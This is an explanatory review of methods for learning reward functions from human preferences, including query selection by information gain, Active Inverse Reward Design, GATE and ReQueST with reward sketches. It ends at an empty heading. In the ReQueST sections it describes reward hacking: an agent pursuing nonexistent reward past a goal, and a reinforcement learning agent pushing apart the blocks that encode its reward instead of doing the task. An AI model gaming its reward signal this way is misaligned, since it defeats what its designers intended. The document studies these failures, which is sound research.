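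Synthesis lost its advantage over the ready-made set when the learner could ask about any combination of feature totals without producing matching clips. Choosing questions actively was still important in this test. A list can cover combinations of five totals well, but not the starting positions and controls that make up a pair of clips. Synthesis therefore helps because realistic clips are hard to enumerate. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) compares choosing pairs from a fixed set with generating new ones, for controllers that repeatedly plan a short way ahead. It finds that both can outperform random sampling.

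The user study of Sadigh and colleagues tested only whether people could use the method to arrive at reasonable driving. Each person answered ten questions and then used a seven-point scale to rate driving based on the learned weights, slightly altered weights and heavily altered weights. People preferred the driving based on the learned weights, but most of them ended up with very similar weights, so the study does not show that the method can adapt a car to an individual. Sadigh and colleagues attribute the similarity to the limited features and simulator. It may also have come partly from the reference distribution the learner started with, which ten answers had to shift.

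### Questions that people can answer

Choosing questions with evenly balanced answers can produce questions that people can't answer reliably. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, at anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. Under the volume-removal rule, the robot splits the range in half by asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The person can't tell these speeds apart, so their answer is close to random.

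In the extreme case, the two clips are identical. The learner then expects each answer half of the time, which Bıyık and colleagues prove gives the highest possible volume removal score. Either answer halves the probability of every reward function, which removes half of the volume but leaves the reward functions as likely relative to one another as before. The researchers argue that the method had worked in practice because the search usually stopped at a fairly good question before it found this useless one.

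They replace volume removal with *information gain*, the amount by which an answer is expected to reduce the learner's uncertainty about the weights. One can write it as

I = H(q) − E_w[ H(q | w) ]

H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a set of possible answers it is −Σ P(q) log₂ P(q), which is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The term H(q) is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say, and E_w[H(q | w)] is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the person's weights, averaged over the weights it considers possible. The remainder comes from the person's hesitation and mistakes. A question scores highly if the learner can't predict the answer but the person can give it confidently.

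Suppose only two reward functions are possible, one cautious and one hurried, and they are equally likely. The table compares three pairs of clips. The expected volume removed is 1 − P(A)² − P(B)², where P(A) and P(B) are the learner's overall probabilities for the two answers.

| Pair of clips | Chance of choosing A if cautious | Chance of choosing A if hurried | Expected volume removed | Information gain |
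|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical clips | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| A gentle drive (A) and a fast one (B) | 90% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.53 bits |
| A safe drive (A) and a crash (B) | 90% | 90% | 0.18 | 0 bits |

For the identical clips, the learner has 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer, but so does the person, so the information gain is zero. For the gentle and fast drives, the learner also has 1 bit of uncertainty, but a person who gives their more likely answer nine times in ten has an entropy of only −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. Volume removal gives these two pairs the same score. It gives a lower score to the choice between a safe drive and a crash, where the learner can predict the answer, but that score is still positive even though the learner would gain nothing from the answer.

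The two criteria select different questions only because people make mistakes. If everyone always chose the better clip, the second entropy term would be zero, and both criteria would select the question with the most evenly balanced answers.

Information gain can also be positive for questions that are useful only in combination. For the passenger who is probably nervous, the first question had no value on its own, but it yields 0.12 bits. The drawback is that the question about the ferry can score well too, because information gain measures how much the learner finds out about the reward function, whether or not that affects what the agent does.

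Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal in four simulated tasks, using 100 randomly generated reward functions to simulate users' answers. Learning was faster with information gain in all four, and the simulated users made fewer mistakes, especially early on. They made only slightly fewer mistakes than with random questions, so much of the improvement came from avoiding the unusually hard questions that volume removal produces. Information gain also did better when three of the tasks were repeated without the fixed list of 500,000 pairs from which questions had been picked. The list could have put volume removal at a disadvantage, since a search through a list does not get stuck before it reaches the worst questions.

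In the study with people, 15 participants judged simulated driving and a simulated robot that tosses an object into baskets, and 12 judged the movements of a real robot arm. Everyone answered 15 questions from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had chosen each one. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the driving and tossing tasks, they also said significantly less often that they could not tell the two options apart. They then compared the behaviour each method had learned in these two tasks, and on average preferred the behaviour learned with information gain (p < 0.05).

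This is better evidence than the simulations, because people did not have to follow the choice model. But they may have followed it more closely than usual. Before the questions began, each participant ranked plain-language descriptions of the features, a step meant to make their answers more consistent. This could have encouraged them to judge clips by the same few features the learner used, which people may not otherwise do.

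Another limitation is that the method predicts a person's confidence only from the difference between the two clips' returns. A pair with a large difference therefore counts as easy, even if the clips differ in so many ways that a person struggles to compare them. Bıyık and colleagues suggest letting people answer "about equal", which reduced mistakes in the simulations. They also suggest giving each question a penalty, which can be smaller for pairs that differ mainly in one feature.

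Once questions have a cost, the learner can also stop asking when even the best available question would yield less information than it costs. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal, because information has diminishing returns. A question can't be expected to reveal more after other answers than it would now, so if no single question is worth its cost, no series of questions is either. The proof doesn't cover the value of information, which can increase from one question to the next, as it did with the nervous passenger. To use the rule, someone also has to decide how many bits a minute of a person's time is worth.

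### Asking about reward functions

Clips can be generated from reward functions that somebody might plausibly hold. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), for example, prepared 7,000 pairs of clips from 40 traffic situations and 19 plausible reward functions, none of which would encourage crashes. Each clip showed the best possible driving according to one of the 19, so a person who compared two clips was in effect comparing two reward functions.

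*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) asks the designer directly to make this comparison. It builds on *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which treats a hand-written reward function as evidence of what its designer wants. Designers usually check such a function only in the situations they have in mind, so it may be a poor guide to what they want in others.

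Mindermann and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that buys airline tickets for Alice, who would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward function until the program picks the right ticket from a training list, a $7 nonstop flight. Because the program never wrongly chose an overnight flight during this process, she forgets to penalise them, and it later buys one. How she felt about overnight flights could not have been inferred from her reward function.

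Their method would offer Alice two reward functions that both ignore stopovers. With one, the program would buy a $6 overnight flight from the training list, and with the other, an $8 daytime flight. She would rather have the $7 flight than either, but she prefers the $8 flight to the $6 one, which shows that she dislikes flying overnight. Observing only her favourite option could never have shown this. If there are ten reward functions, asking her to name the best one has ten possible outcomes, whereas asking her to compare them in pairs can reveal which of 3,628,800 possible orders she ranks them in.

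The learner assumes that Alice is more likely to choose a reward function if it leads to behaviour that is better by her own standard. It looks for the set of options with the highest information gain. There are about 75 million ways to choose five reward functions from a pool of 100, so it builds the set one function at a time, which takes about 500 evaluations. This worked as well as searching through 10,000 random sets.

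Mindermann and colleagues also let the designer adjust one weight of the reward function while the learner fixes the others. They imagine her moving a slider and watching how the behaviour changes. One such question covers many reward functions, and she doesn't have to choose between two options that differ in a dozen respects.

The tests used a choice among 100 flights and a small grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. The researchers measured how much reward the agent lost in 100 new environments because of what it had failed to learn. Even randomly chosen small questions led to smaller losses than the original method after as few as five answers, and actively chosen ones reduced the losses further. Larger sets of options were more useful at first, but this result depends on the assumption that people choose as accurately from a long list as from a short one, which Mindermann and colleagues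 call unrealistic. There was no user study, and all the answers came from a program that used the learner's own model of how people choose, with exactly the same error rate.

One of their tests shows a general weakness of choosing questions by uncertainty. The true reward depended on combinations of features, but the learner assumed a simple weighted sum. It became confident and still performed badly in new environments. Information gain measures uncertainty only among the reward functions that the learner considers, so if the right one isn't among them, a series of apparently informative questions can lead it to a wrong answer. When the learner did consider combinations, it could learn them from questions about simple weighted sums alone. It still can't learn about a feature that never appears in the training environment, because no choice Alice makes there can depend on that feature.

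### Asking in words

People can also judge hypothetical cases described in writing. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) use the language model GPT-4 to write the questions, an approach they call generative active task elicitation (GATE). GPT-4 generates each question from a description of the task and the conversation so far. In one version, it generates an edge case for the person to judge, such as stealing a loaf from a large corporation to feed a family that can't afford food. The other versions use yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person enjoys articles about health, or open-ended questions. Afterwards, GPT-4 uses the whole conversation to predict the person's judgements of new cases.

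In this method, the model is instructed to ask a question that is informative and easy to answer, but no information gain is calculated. Its skill at choosing questions therefore depends on what it learned in training. Li and colleagues suggest adding an explicit measure of uncertainty in future.

The researchers tested GATE with 388 people on three topics: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Each person spent five minutes answering questions, labelling examples or writing a description of their preferences, and then judged a set of test cases. The researchers measured how much and how quickly this input raised the probability that GPT-4 gave to the person's judgements of the test cases.

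Talking to the person improved the predictions on all three subjects, although for email addresses only the invented edge cases produced a significant improvement. GATE beat written descriptions less consistently, in six of ten comparisons, or seven when speed also counted. Yes-or-no questions did better than written descriptions on every subject, but there were too few participants to establish a significant difference for the ethics of stealing. For articles, GATE also beat labelling examples from an existing collection, most clearly with open-ended questions. People generally found answering questions less demanding than writing a description.

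The email task shows how concrete cases can correct what people say about their preferences. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". In this task, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with written descriptions of preferences than with no information, though the difference may be noise. An interviewer could shift people's preferences, so Li and colleagues compared the test answers of people who had talked to GPT-4 with those of people who had written descriptions, and found no such shift.

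In exploratory tests where a language model played the person, Li and colleagues found no significant difference between picking examples from a fixed collection at random, by uncertainty or by variety. This conflicts with the large gains from careful selection in the driving simulations. One possible reason is that GPT-4 already contains a great deal of information about which tastes go together, while the driving learner starts with none about which weights are likely. Generated questions may therefore work better than examples from the collection more because of their form than because they are carefully chosen.

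The study involved far more people than the robot experiments, but it measured only whether answers about some hypothetical cases predict answers about others. It did not check whether participants later read the articles they said they would like.

In *PRIMT* (2025), a method for training simulated robots, foundation models (large models trained on broad data, such as GPT-4) write trajectories for the robot and judge which trajectory in a pair is better. They also write counterfactual variants, which show what would have happened if part of a trajectory had been different. The paper can therefore show whether synthesised trajectories help a robot learn from a model's judgements, but it provides no evidence about how people would judge them. Whether a model can stand in for a person seems to depend on the subject. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4 answer as imaginary people described in short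 biographies, it imitated human participants well on articles and email addresses, but not on the ethics of stealing bread.

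## How does ReQueST learn a reward model from synthesised trajectories?

The driving queries of Sadigh and colleagues depended on a simulator with known physics and a short list of features meant to cover everything the person cared about. Designers often have neither. ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization", replaces the simulator with a dynamics model trained on recorded experience. It represents the person's reward function with neural networks, which can work from raw images as well as hand-picked features. Reddy and colleagues presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2020.

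The algorithm has five steps:

1. Train a generative model on recorded experience, so that the computer can invent plausible starting states and predict what follows from each action.
2. Synthesise a trajectory that scores highly on an acquisition function, with a penalty for being unrealistic. Do this for each of four acquisition functions.
3. Ask the person to label every step of these trajectories as good, neutral or unsafe.
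4. Retrain the reward model on all the labels collected so far, and return to step 2.
5. Once the person is satisfied with the reward model, deploy an agent that plans its actions with both models.

The agent does not act in its environment until step 5, whereas in the procedure of Christiano and colleagues the agent acted while it was learning from the person.

### A simulator made from recordings

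A generative model produces new examples that resemble its training data. The one in ReQueST has two parts. The first gives a probability p(s₀) to each possible starting state, and the second, the dynamics model, gives a probability p(s′ | s, a) to each state s′ that could follow when the agent takes action a in state s. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole trajectory τ:

p(τ) = p(s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

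Nobody has to label the recordings, because this model learns only what happens and has no information about whether it is good.

In Car Racing, each state is a picture, and predicting thousands of pixels directly is difficult. Reddy and colleagues therefore used a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. One compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and the other turns such a list back into a picture. A third network, with a memory of earlier steps, predicts how the list will change after each action. A synthesised clip is a series of these lists decoded into pictures. If the recordings contained few skids, skids in the clips may look wrong or follow the wrong physics, and the person will then be judging those errors along with the driving.

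### From labels to rewards

Labels for single steps are more specific than comparisons between clips. If the car leaves the road in the fourth second of a clip, the person can mark that moment as unsafe, whereas a comparison shows only that this clip was worse than the other. But labelling each step takes more work per clip. It also requires an absolute judgement, and Christiano and colleagues had chosen comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores. Using three broad categories probably reduces that problem, since "unsafe" is easier to apply consistently than a mark out of ten.

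The reward model is a classifier that predicts how likely the person is to give each label. The designer assigns a number to each label, and the predicted reward is the average of these numbers, weighted by the predicted probabilities. Suppose good steps are worth 1, neutral ones 0 and unsafe ones −10. A step with probability 0.7 of being good, 0.2 of being neutral and 0.1 of being unsafe then has a predicted reward of 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, so the agent tends to avoid it even though it is probably good.

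In this form, the method doesn't learn how the person weighs progress against danger, because the designer sets the numbers that determine this in advance. The person also can't express that hitting a cyclist is far worse than hitting a parked car, since both get the same label. This limit comes from the labels rather than from the use of hypothetical trajectories. Leike and Reddy describe a more general version in which the person gives each step a numerical reward, which could express the difference if people can give such numbers reliably.

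ReQueST trains several classifiers, called an *ensemble*, on the same labels, using a method from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). Each network starts from different random weights and is trained with a penalty that is lowest on average when its predicted probabilities match the true ones, such as the −log P used for comparisons. The networks make similar predictions where there are plenty of labels. Elsewhere the labels constrain them less, so their predictions can differ, and ReQueST uses these differences to find where it needs more labels.

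### Four reasons to ask about a trajectory

The ideal query would have the highest value of information, but calculating that value takes too much computation. Reddy and colleagues instead use four acquisition functions that are quick to compute. In the table, m is the number of classifiers, pᵢ is the set of label probabilities predicted by classifier i, and p̄ is the average of these predictions. R̂ is the predicted reward of a step, and the last row compares the candidate τ with each of the N trajectories τ′ that already have labels.

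| What the query maximises | Score for a trajectory τ | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Jᵤ(τ) = sum over steps of (1/m) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄) | Get labels where the classifiers disagree |
| Predicted reward | J₊(τ) = sum over steps of R̂(s, a, s′) | Find behaviour that the model wrongly rates highly |
| Low predicted reward | J₋(τ) = −J₊(τ) | Collect examples of unsafe states |
| Novelty | Jₙ(τ) = −(1/N) Σ exp(−d(τ, τ′)) | Cover states unlike any already labelled |

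KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when they are identical.

In the novelty score, d is the distance between two trajectories. A labelled trajectory identical to the candidate contributes exp(0) = 1 to the sum, while one at a distance of 3 contributes only 0.05. If there are two labelled trajectories, a candidate at distances of 0.1 and 3 from them scores −0.48, and a candidate at a distance of 2 from both scores −0.14. The search therefore favours the second candidate, because the first nearly duplicates a labelled trajectory. The score does not depend on predicted rewards, so the search can produce trajectories that the reward model gives no reason to explore.

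Low-reward queries help the reward model identify unsafe states. These states may be rare in the recordings, and a classifier trained on few examples will locate their boundary poorly. Searching for the trajectory with the lowest predicted reward yields either more examples of unsafe states, which make the boundary more accurate, or a harmless trajectory that the model had wrongly rated as bad. If such errors went uncorrected, the agent might avoid a safe road.

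### What disagreement measures

The uncertainty score is an estimate of the information gain described in the previous section, applied to labels instead of comparisons. For a single step, writing out the definition of KL gives

(1/m) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄) = (1/m) Σᵢ Σ_c pᵢ(c) log₂ pᵢ(c) − (1/m) Σᵢ Σ_c pᵢ(c) log₂ p̄(c)

where c runs over the three labels. The first term on the right is minus the average entropy of the classifiers' predictions. In the second, the average of pᵢ(c) over all the classifiers is p̄(c), so the term becomes −Σ_c p̄(c) log₂ p̄(c), which is the entropy of the average prediction. The whole score is therefore

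H(p̄) − (1/m) Σᵢ H(pᵢ)

The table works this out for an ensemble of four classifiers and three imaginary steps of a clip.

| What the clip shows | Predictions | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two wheels on the edge line | All four: 50% neutral, 50% unsafe | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| An unfamiliar road surface | Two: 95% neutral, 5% unsafe. Two: 5% neutral, 95% unsafe | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
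| Black ice that looks like a wet road | All four: 98% neutral, 2% unsafe | 0.14 bits | 0.14 bits | 0 bits |

The search passes over the edge line because all the classifiers give equally uncertain predictions for it. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues recommended the difference between the two entropies for this reason in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011). A learner that uses only the entropy of the average prediction can keep querying borderline or noisy cases, even though another answer would teach it almost nothing. The difference selects cases where each model is confident but their predictions conflict. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) still describes this difference as a popular measure.

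The four networks may also all predict 50:50 for a step because they have seen almost no labels. The score is zero then too, so it doesn't distinguish a question with no clear answer from one that none of the networks has learned to answer.

The black ice is more dangerous because the classifiers all make the same wrong prediction with high confidence. The same problem arises in engineering, where neural networks can replace slow physical simulations. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) warns that networks that have converged on similar solutions produce low uncertainty estimates even if their shared prediction is inaccurate. It also notes that measuring disagreement involves no explicit comparison with the training data. The novelty score does make this comparison, so it could lead ReQueST to ask about the icy road if that road differs enough from the labelled ones.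 High-reward queries can also reveal the mistake if the classifiers predict a high reward for the icy road.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, raise two further objections to the measure. Training large neural networks takes a lot of compute, so ensembles usually have only five to ten members, which is too few to give more than a coarse estimate of the range of plausible predictions. They also object that the measure isn't highest when the learner is completely ignorant. With two possible labels, a completely ignorant learner regards every probability of "unsafe" from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and it scores 0.28 bits. A learner that is certain a kind of state always gets the same label, but has no idea which, scores a full bit.

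That ranking is an odd way to measure how little a model knows, but it makes sense for choosing questions, because the second learner learns everything from one answer and the first learns only a little. Wimmer and colleagues note that active learning uses the measure for a slightly different purpose from the one they criticise. ReQueST's small ensemble is a more serious concern, since an unusual but correct prediction about a state may not appear among only five networks.

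Adding up the scores of the steps creates another distortion. Fifty nearly identical frames of a scene where the reward model's uncertainty is high score about fifty times as much as one frame, although one label would resolve most of the uncertainty about all of them. In the Car Racing clip that maximises uncertainty, the car drives to the edge of the road and slows down, as one would expect when every additional frame in an uncertain state raises the score.

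### Informative or realistic

For each acquisition function J, ReQueST searches for the trajectory that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

The logarithm of p(τ) is lower for trajectories that are less probable under the generative model, and λ, a number chosen by the designer, sets the weight of this term. The search starts with a trajectory and repeatedly changes it slightly in the direction that raises the total. Sadigh and colleagues had also searched this way, but adjusted only the controls and starting positions, so their clips always obeyed the simulator's physics. ReQueST can also adjust the states, so a car in one of its clips may jump sideways between two frames if the jump raises J by more than it lowers λ log p(τ).

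Suppose clip A has an uncertainty score of 0.7 and a log probability of −10, and clip B has a score of 0.5 and a log probability of −2. With λ = 0.01, the totals are 0.6 for A and 0.48 for B, so the person sees A. With λ = 0.1, they are −0.3 and 0.3, so the person sees B. The choice switches at λ = 0.025. A value of λ that suits one acquisition function may not suit another, because their scales differ. The novelty score lies between −1 and 0, while the total predicted reward of a long clip can be in the hundreds.

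Clips from Car Racing on Reddy, Dragan and colleagues' project page show how the setting changes the queries. When the researchers tuned the method for realism, the high-reward query showed the car driving down the road and taking a bend, and the low-reward query showed it leaving the road as fast as possible. The novelty query showed the car standing still, presumably because it was moving in most of the labelled clips. When they tuned the method to be informative, most clips kept the same general character but were less realistic and more aggressively optimised for their scores. Only the novelty query changed completely, with the car heading for the boundary of the map, where the track and the grass end and there is only white.

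A person shown the white void has to decide what "unsafe" means at the edge of the drawn world. The answer might help if the agent could ever get there, but for most purposes the question is wasted. Reddy and colleagues varied λ and found that the best setting differed between domains. However, their users were programs, which do not get confused by strange pictures, so the tests could not measure the main drawback of a low λ. Real people would probably need more realistic queries than these results suggest.

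### Planning with both models

Most of the agents described so far learn a policy by trial and error. The agent in ReQueST uses *model predictive control* (MPC), which means that it plans a short way ahead, acts, and then plans again. At time t it searches for the next H actions that maximise the total predicted reward

R̂(s_t, a_t, s_t+1) + … + R̂(s_t+H−1, a_t+H−1, s_t+H)

where the dynamics model predicts all the states after s_t. It carries out only the first of these actions. Then it observes the state it has actually reached and repeats the search from there. If the model expected the car to be in the middle of the lane and it has drifted half a metre to the left, the next plan starts from the true position, so small errors don't accumulate.

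Leike and Reddy chose MPC because it allows the agent to avoid unsafe states from the start. An agent that learns by trial and error has to drive into the ditch to discover the penalty for it. A planning agent can predict that a certain turn leads to the ditch, find that the reward model gives the ditch a low reward, and turn the other way. This protection depends on both models being accurate and the planning horizon H being long enough. If the car needs three seconds to stop and the plan covers only two, the ditch will appear in the plan too late for the car to brake.

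The agent plans by looking for whatever the reward model rates most highly, so it will tend to find cases where the predicted reward is too high. High-reward queries use the same kind of search, because J₊ is the quantity that the planner maximises. Apart from the realism penalty and the length of the plan, such a query shows the person what the agent would try to do if someone deployed it now.

Reddy and colleagues give an example from a navigation run on the flat map described earlier, with the trap in the upper right. Early in training, the reward model learned that moving up and to the right, towards the goal, was good. It wrongly extended this pattern past the goal and predicted high reward in a region where the true reward was not high. The queries that maximised predicted reward were trajectories into that region. The simulated user's labels contradicted the prediction, and after retraining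 the model no longer rated the region highly.

An agent deployed before this correction would have gone past the goal seeking reward that did not exist, which is a simple case of reward hacking. Uncertainty queries might have missed the mistake if all the classifiers had extended the pattern in the same way. High-reward queries found it because they test the model's most optimistic predictions, whether or not the classifiers agree. They can test only behaviour that the search finds and the generative model can produce, so a loophole that exists in the real environment but not in the learned simulator would not be corrected before deployment.

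### Three tests with simulated users

In the experiments, a program that knew the true rewards supplied every label. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two methods adapted from earlier work. Both collect labels on trajectories that an agent has carried out in the training environment. The agent acts at random in one method, while in the other it tries to maximise the reward predicted by the current reward model, much as in the procedure of Christiano and colleagues. The main tests placed the agent in starting states unlike those it had met in training, to see whether the reward model still worked.

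The simplest test used MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. The state is a picture, the action is to name a digit, and the agent earns a reward for the right name. The action doesn't affect which pictures come later, so the experiment tests only whether synthesised pictures are good training examples. They were more useful than the pictures the agent came across in training, but the comparison favoured them because the generative model had already been trained on the digits that would appear in the test. ReQueST could therefore synthesise unlabelled examples of those digits and have them labelled, while the other methods could get labels only for pictures the agent encountered.

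In the navigation test, the agent trained from the lower left corner and started the final test in the upper right, close to the trap. ReQueST's reward model marked out the trap accurately, while the comparison methods learned nothing about it. The charts that Leike and Reddy published show what this meant for the agent:

| Method | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that ended in the trap |
|---|---|---|
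| ReQueST | About 60 to 80% once it had enough labels | From about 90% with few labels to almost none |
| Comparison methods | About 0% | About 70 to 90% |

These values are approximate. ReQueST's agent eventually stopped falling into the trap but still missed the goal in at least a fifth of the runs, so some runs must have ended in neither place. The reward model had learned what to avoid more reliably than the agent had learned to reach the goal.

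The navigation test left out much of what makes the method difficult. Reddy and colleagues wrote the rules of movement into the program, so the method did not rely on a learned dynamics model that might be wrong. They also used single-step queries instead of longer trajectories and chose a layout that favoured synthesis. The result shows that a reward model can learn about a danger no agent has visited, provided that the simulator is exact and the user never errs, but it does not measure how often the method would recognise danger on a road.

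Car Racing is the most demanding of the three tests because the dynamics model had to learn from pictures. The agent had to visit as many new patches of road as possible and keep off the grass. ReQueST's best total reward was near 1,700, while the comparison methods stayed below 1,000. These rewards can't be the game's built-in score, which never exceeds 1,000, so they are useful only for comparing the methods. Each synthesised trajectory in this test had to start from a real frame and be physically feasible according to the dynamics model. ReQueST therefore succeeded by imagining what could happen next in a real situation, so the result provides less support for inventing whole situations from nothing.

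Reddy and colleagues also removed some of the four kinds of query to see which ones mattered, and found that none is always best. This is a reason to keep all four, because a designer starting on a new task cannot know which one will prove unnecessary. However, the person may then spend much of their time answering queries that contribute little.

The advantage disappeared when the test used the same starting states as training. ReQueST then did no better than the comparison methods, and sometimes did worse. This is probably because an agent's own runs already cover the states it will meet again, so labelling imagined, unfamiliar states leaves fewer labels for the familiar ones. The pattern fits the theoretical result of Skalse and colleagues that unusual questions matter most when conditions will change. On this evidence, a designer who expects no change, and whose agent can explore without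 doing harm, has little reason to prefer ReQueST.

### The danger of collecting the recordings

Leike and Reddy wrote that, to their knowledge, ReQueST was the first reward modelling method that both learns safely about unsafe states and scales to neural networks that take images as input. "Safely" applies only to the stage when the system learns from the person, not to any random exploration that produced the recordings.

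Reddy and colleagues reply that many tasks can share one dynamics model, an argument that gets stronger as the number of tasks grows. Suppose that recording enough random driving to train the model causes 100 collisions with soft barriers, while learning preferences from the car's own behaviour would cause 5 for each passenger. With one passenger, the shared model leads to 20 times as many collisions, but with 1,000 passengers it leads to 100 instead of 5,000. The argument is therefore strong for a manufacturer that will train many agents in the same environment and weak for a single task. It fails if even one visit to an unsafe state would be unacceptable.

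Their other suggestion, to use recordings of safe experts, removes the danger but makes it harder to synthesise queries about unsafe states. A model trained only on careful driving has no data on how a car moves on grass or what the view from a ditch looks like. It will probably assign such scenes a very low probability, and then the term λ log p(τ) steers the search away from them. Lowering λ brings them back, but the model has to simulate them without any training data on the physics involved. Records of past accidents would help most here, since they show unsafe states without anyone having to cause new ones. However, they cover only the kinds of accident that have already happened, and for a new type of robot there may be no records.

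## Does the method work when real people judge imagined trajectories?

ReQueST's original tests used two-dimensional environments, with programs standing in for people. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried the method in a three-dimensional game with human data. The team, which included two people who had worked on ReQueST, paid contractors to explore the game and to judge clips that a learned dynamics model generated from recordings of that exploration.

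### Apples, cliffs and blocks

The agent sees an arena from ground level and can turn or move forwards and backwards. It eats an apple by walking up to it. Two apples lie in the open, and a third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. A run lasts at most 900 steps, or about 15 seconds.

Rahtz and colleagues built two versions of the game with different dangers. In the cliff version, the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge. The block version tests whether an agent interferes with its own reward. The distance between two red blocks indicates the reward, with a gap of about a metre meaning zero and a wider gap meaning more. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent can therefore raise its reward by pushing the blocks apart, without eating anything. The researchers counted any contact with the blocks as unsafe.

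Twenty contractors, working eight hours each, recorded about 15,000 runs in total. They were told to explore as thoroughly as possible without falling off or touching the blocks, and to eat apples only some of the time. A dynamics model trained only on efficient apple collecting would have had little data on the rest of the arena.

### Reward sketches

In the original ReQueST, each step received one of three labels. Rahtz and colleagues instead asked for a *reward sketch*, a curve that a person draws with the mouse to show how well the agent is doing at each moment of a clip. They took the technique from robotics work by Cabi and colleagues (2020). The clip plays forwards or backwards as the mouse moves across the drawing area, and the person can redraw the curve until it looks right.

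The scale ran from −10 to 10, which became rewards from −1 to 1. Contractors drew 0 when no apple was in view, 2.5 for a distant apple and 10 for one very close. If the agent got too near the edge or a block, they drew −10 at once, even if it was also near an apple.

One contractor spent eight hours sketching 500 clips of random actions. After fitting a reward model to these sketches, the researchers synthesised 200 more clips, half to maximise the predicted reward and half to minimise it. A contractor sketched these in two hours. These times don't match the paper's figure of about 90 seconds per sketch, which would make the total 17.5 hours instead of 10, but both totals are far less than the time spent exploring.

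The contractors estimated how far away an apple was, on a scale the researchers had designed, rather than expressing their own preferences. The researchers also looked for sketches that a small reward model fitted badly and corrected the ones that contained errors. The experiment therefore tests whether people can apply a given standard to imperfect, imagined clips. Any version of the method depends on that ability, but applying a given standard is easier than discovering what somebody wants.

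The sketches also left out part of the task. An agent that is rewarded for being near an apple does best by standing beside it forever, because the apple disappears once eaten. The researchers therefore hand-coded a bonus that added 100 points when the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it should when the agent walks up to an apple and eats it. The agent plans 100 steps ahead, and the sketches can contribute at most 1 point per step, so one bonus can outweigh everything else in a plan, including the penalty for going near the edge, even though the contractors' instructions put safety before apples.

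### Fewer falls, fewer apples

For comparison, Rahtz and colleagues trained a standard reinforcement learning agent on the true rewards, 1 point for an apple and −1 for a fall. In the cliff version it learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell off more than 900 times before learning not to. The ReQueST agent ate two apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off in about half of its runs.

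Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard training. The contractors caused all of the ReQueST falls while recording, and the researchers had not tried hard to prevent them. Rahtz and colleagues argue that more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero, which seems likely because players can see the edge.

In the block version, the standard agent pushed the blocks as far apart as it could. This kept its reward high for the rest of the run, whether or not it ate apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, partly because its rewards came from a model of the sketches and never passed through the blocks. It touched the blocks more often than it fell off the cliff, because they stood in its way in the smaller arenas.

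The comparison shows the drawbacks of learning by trial and error, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of hypothetical clips. The contractors could have sketched the recorded runs instead, and an agent could have learned from those sketches. Rahtz and colleagues expect this approach would need more sketches, because the recordings cover only what the contractors happened to do, but they didn't test that prediction.

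Another of their tests addresses the worry that, in the original method, a dynamics model trained only on safe behaviour could not produce clips of danger. They removed every recording that contained an unsafe state, trained a new dynamics model, and collected new sketches on its clips. The resulting agent was about as safe as before. Contractors drew −10 as soon as the agent got too close to the edge, and careful explorers had recorded plenty of views from there, so training did not require clips of falling.

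This works only if a person can recognise the situations surrounding a danger as dangerous. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where nothing looks wrong until the grip opens. They suggest that recordings of dropped plastic cups might help. They also doubt that exploration would be enough for tasks like helicopter aerobatics, where few people can safely reach the unusual states and the recordings would have to include the manoeuvres themselves.

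### Why three labels were not enough

The researchers repeated the experiment with the original kind of feedback. A step was "good" when the agent ate an apple, "unsafe" near the edge or a block, and "neutral" otherwise. The agent trained on these labels barely managed to eat one apple.

Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, so the reward model had about 10 examples of the goal. A sketch is informative whenever an apple is in view, because the curve rises as the agent approaches. The researchers also suspect that labels make it harder to synthesise useful clips. A small change to the actions usually doesn't make the agent eat anything, so the search has no direction to follow, whereas a sketch-based model predicts slightly more reward for each step closer to an apple.

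To write instructions for this richer feedback, a designer has to be able to say what counts as progress. Distance to the nearest apple was a natural choice, but it led to the problem that the bonus had to fix.

More sketches would not have helped much, because the agent's performance levelled off after about 250 of the 700. At the contractors' reported pace, 250 sketches take under four hours. The dynamics model's error, by contrast, fell smoothly as the researchers trained it on more data, up to 100,000 runs of random actions. Even the largest of these models produced blurred or unstable scenes, which the researchers attribute mainly to the model's design.

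### How the apple agent failed

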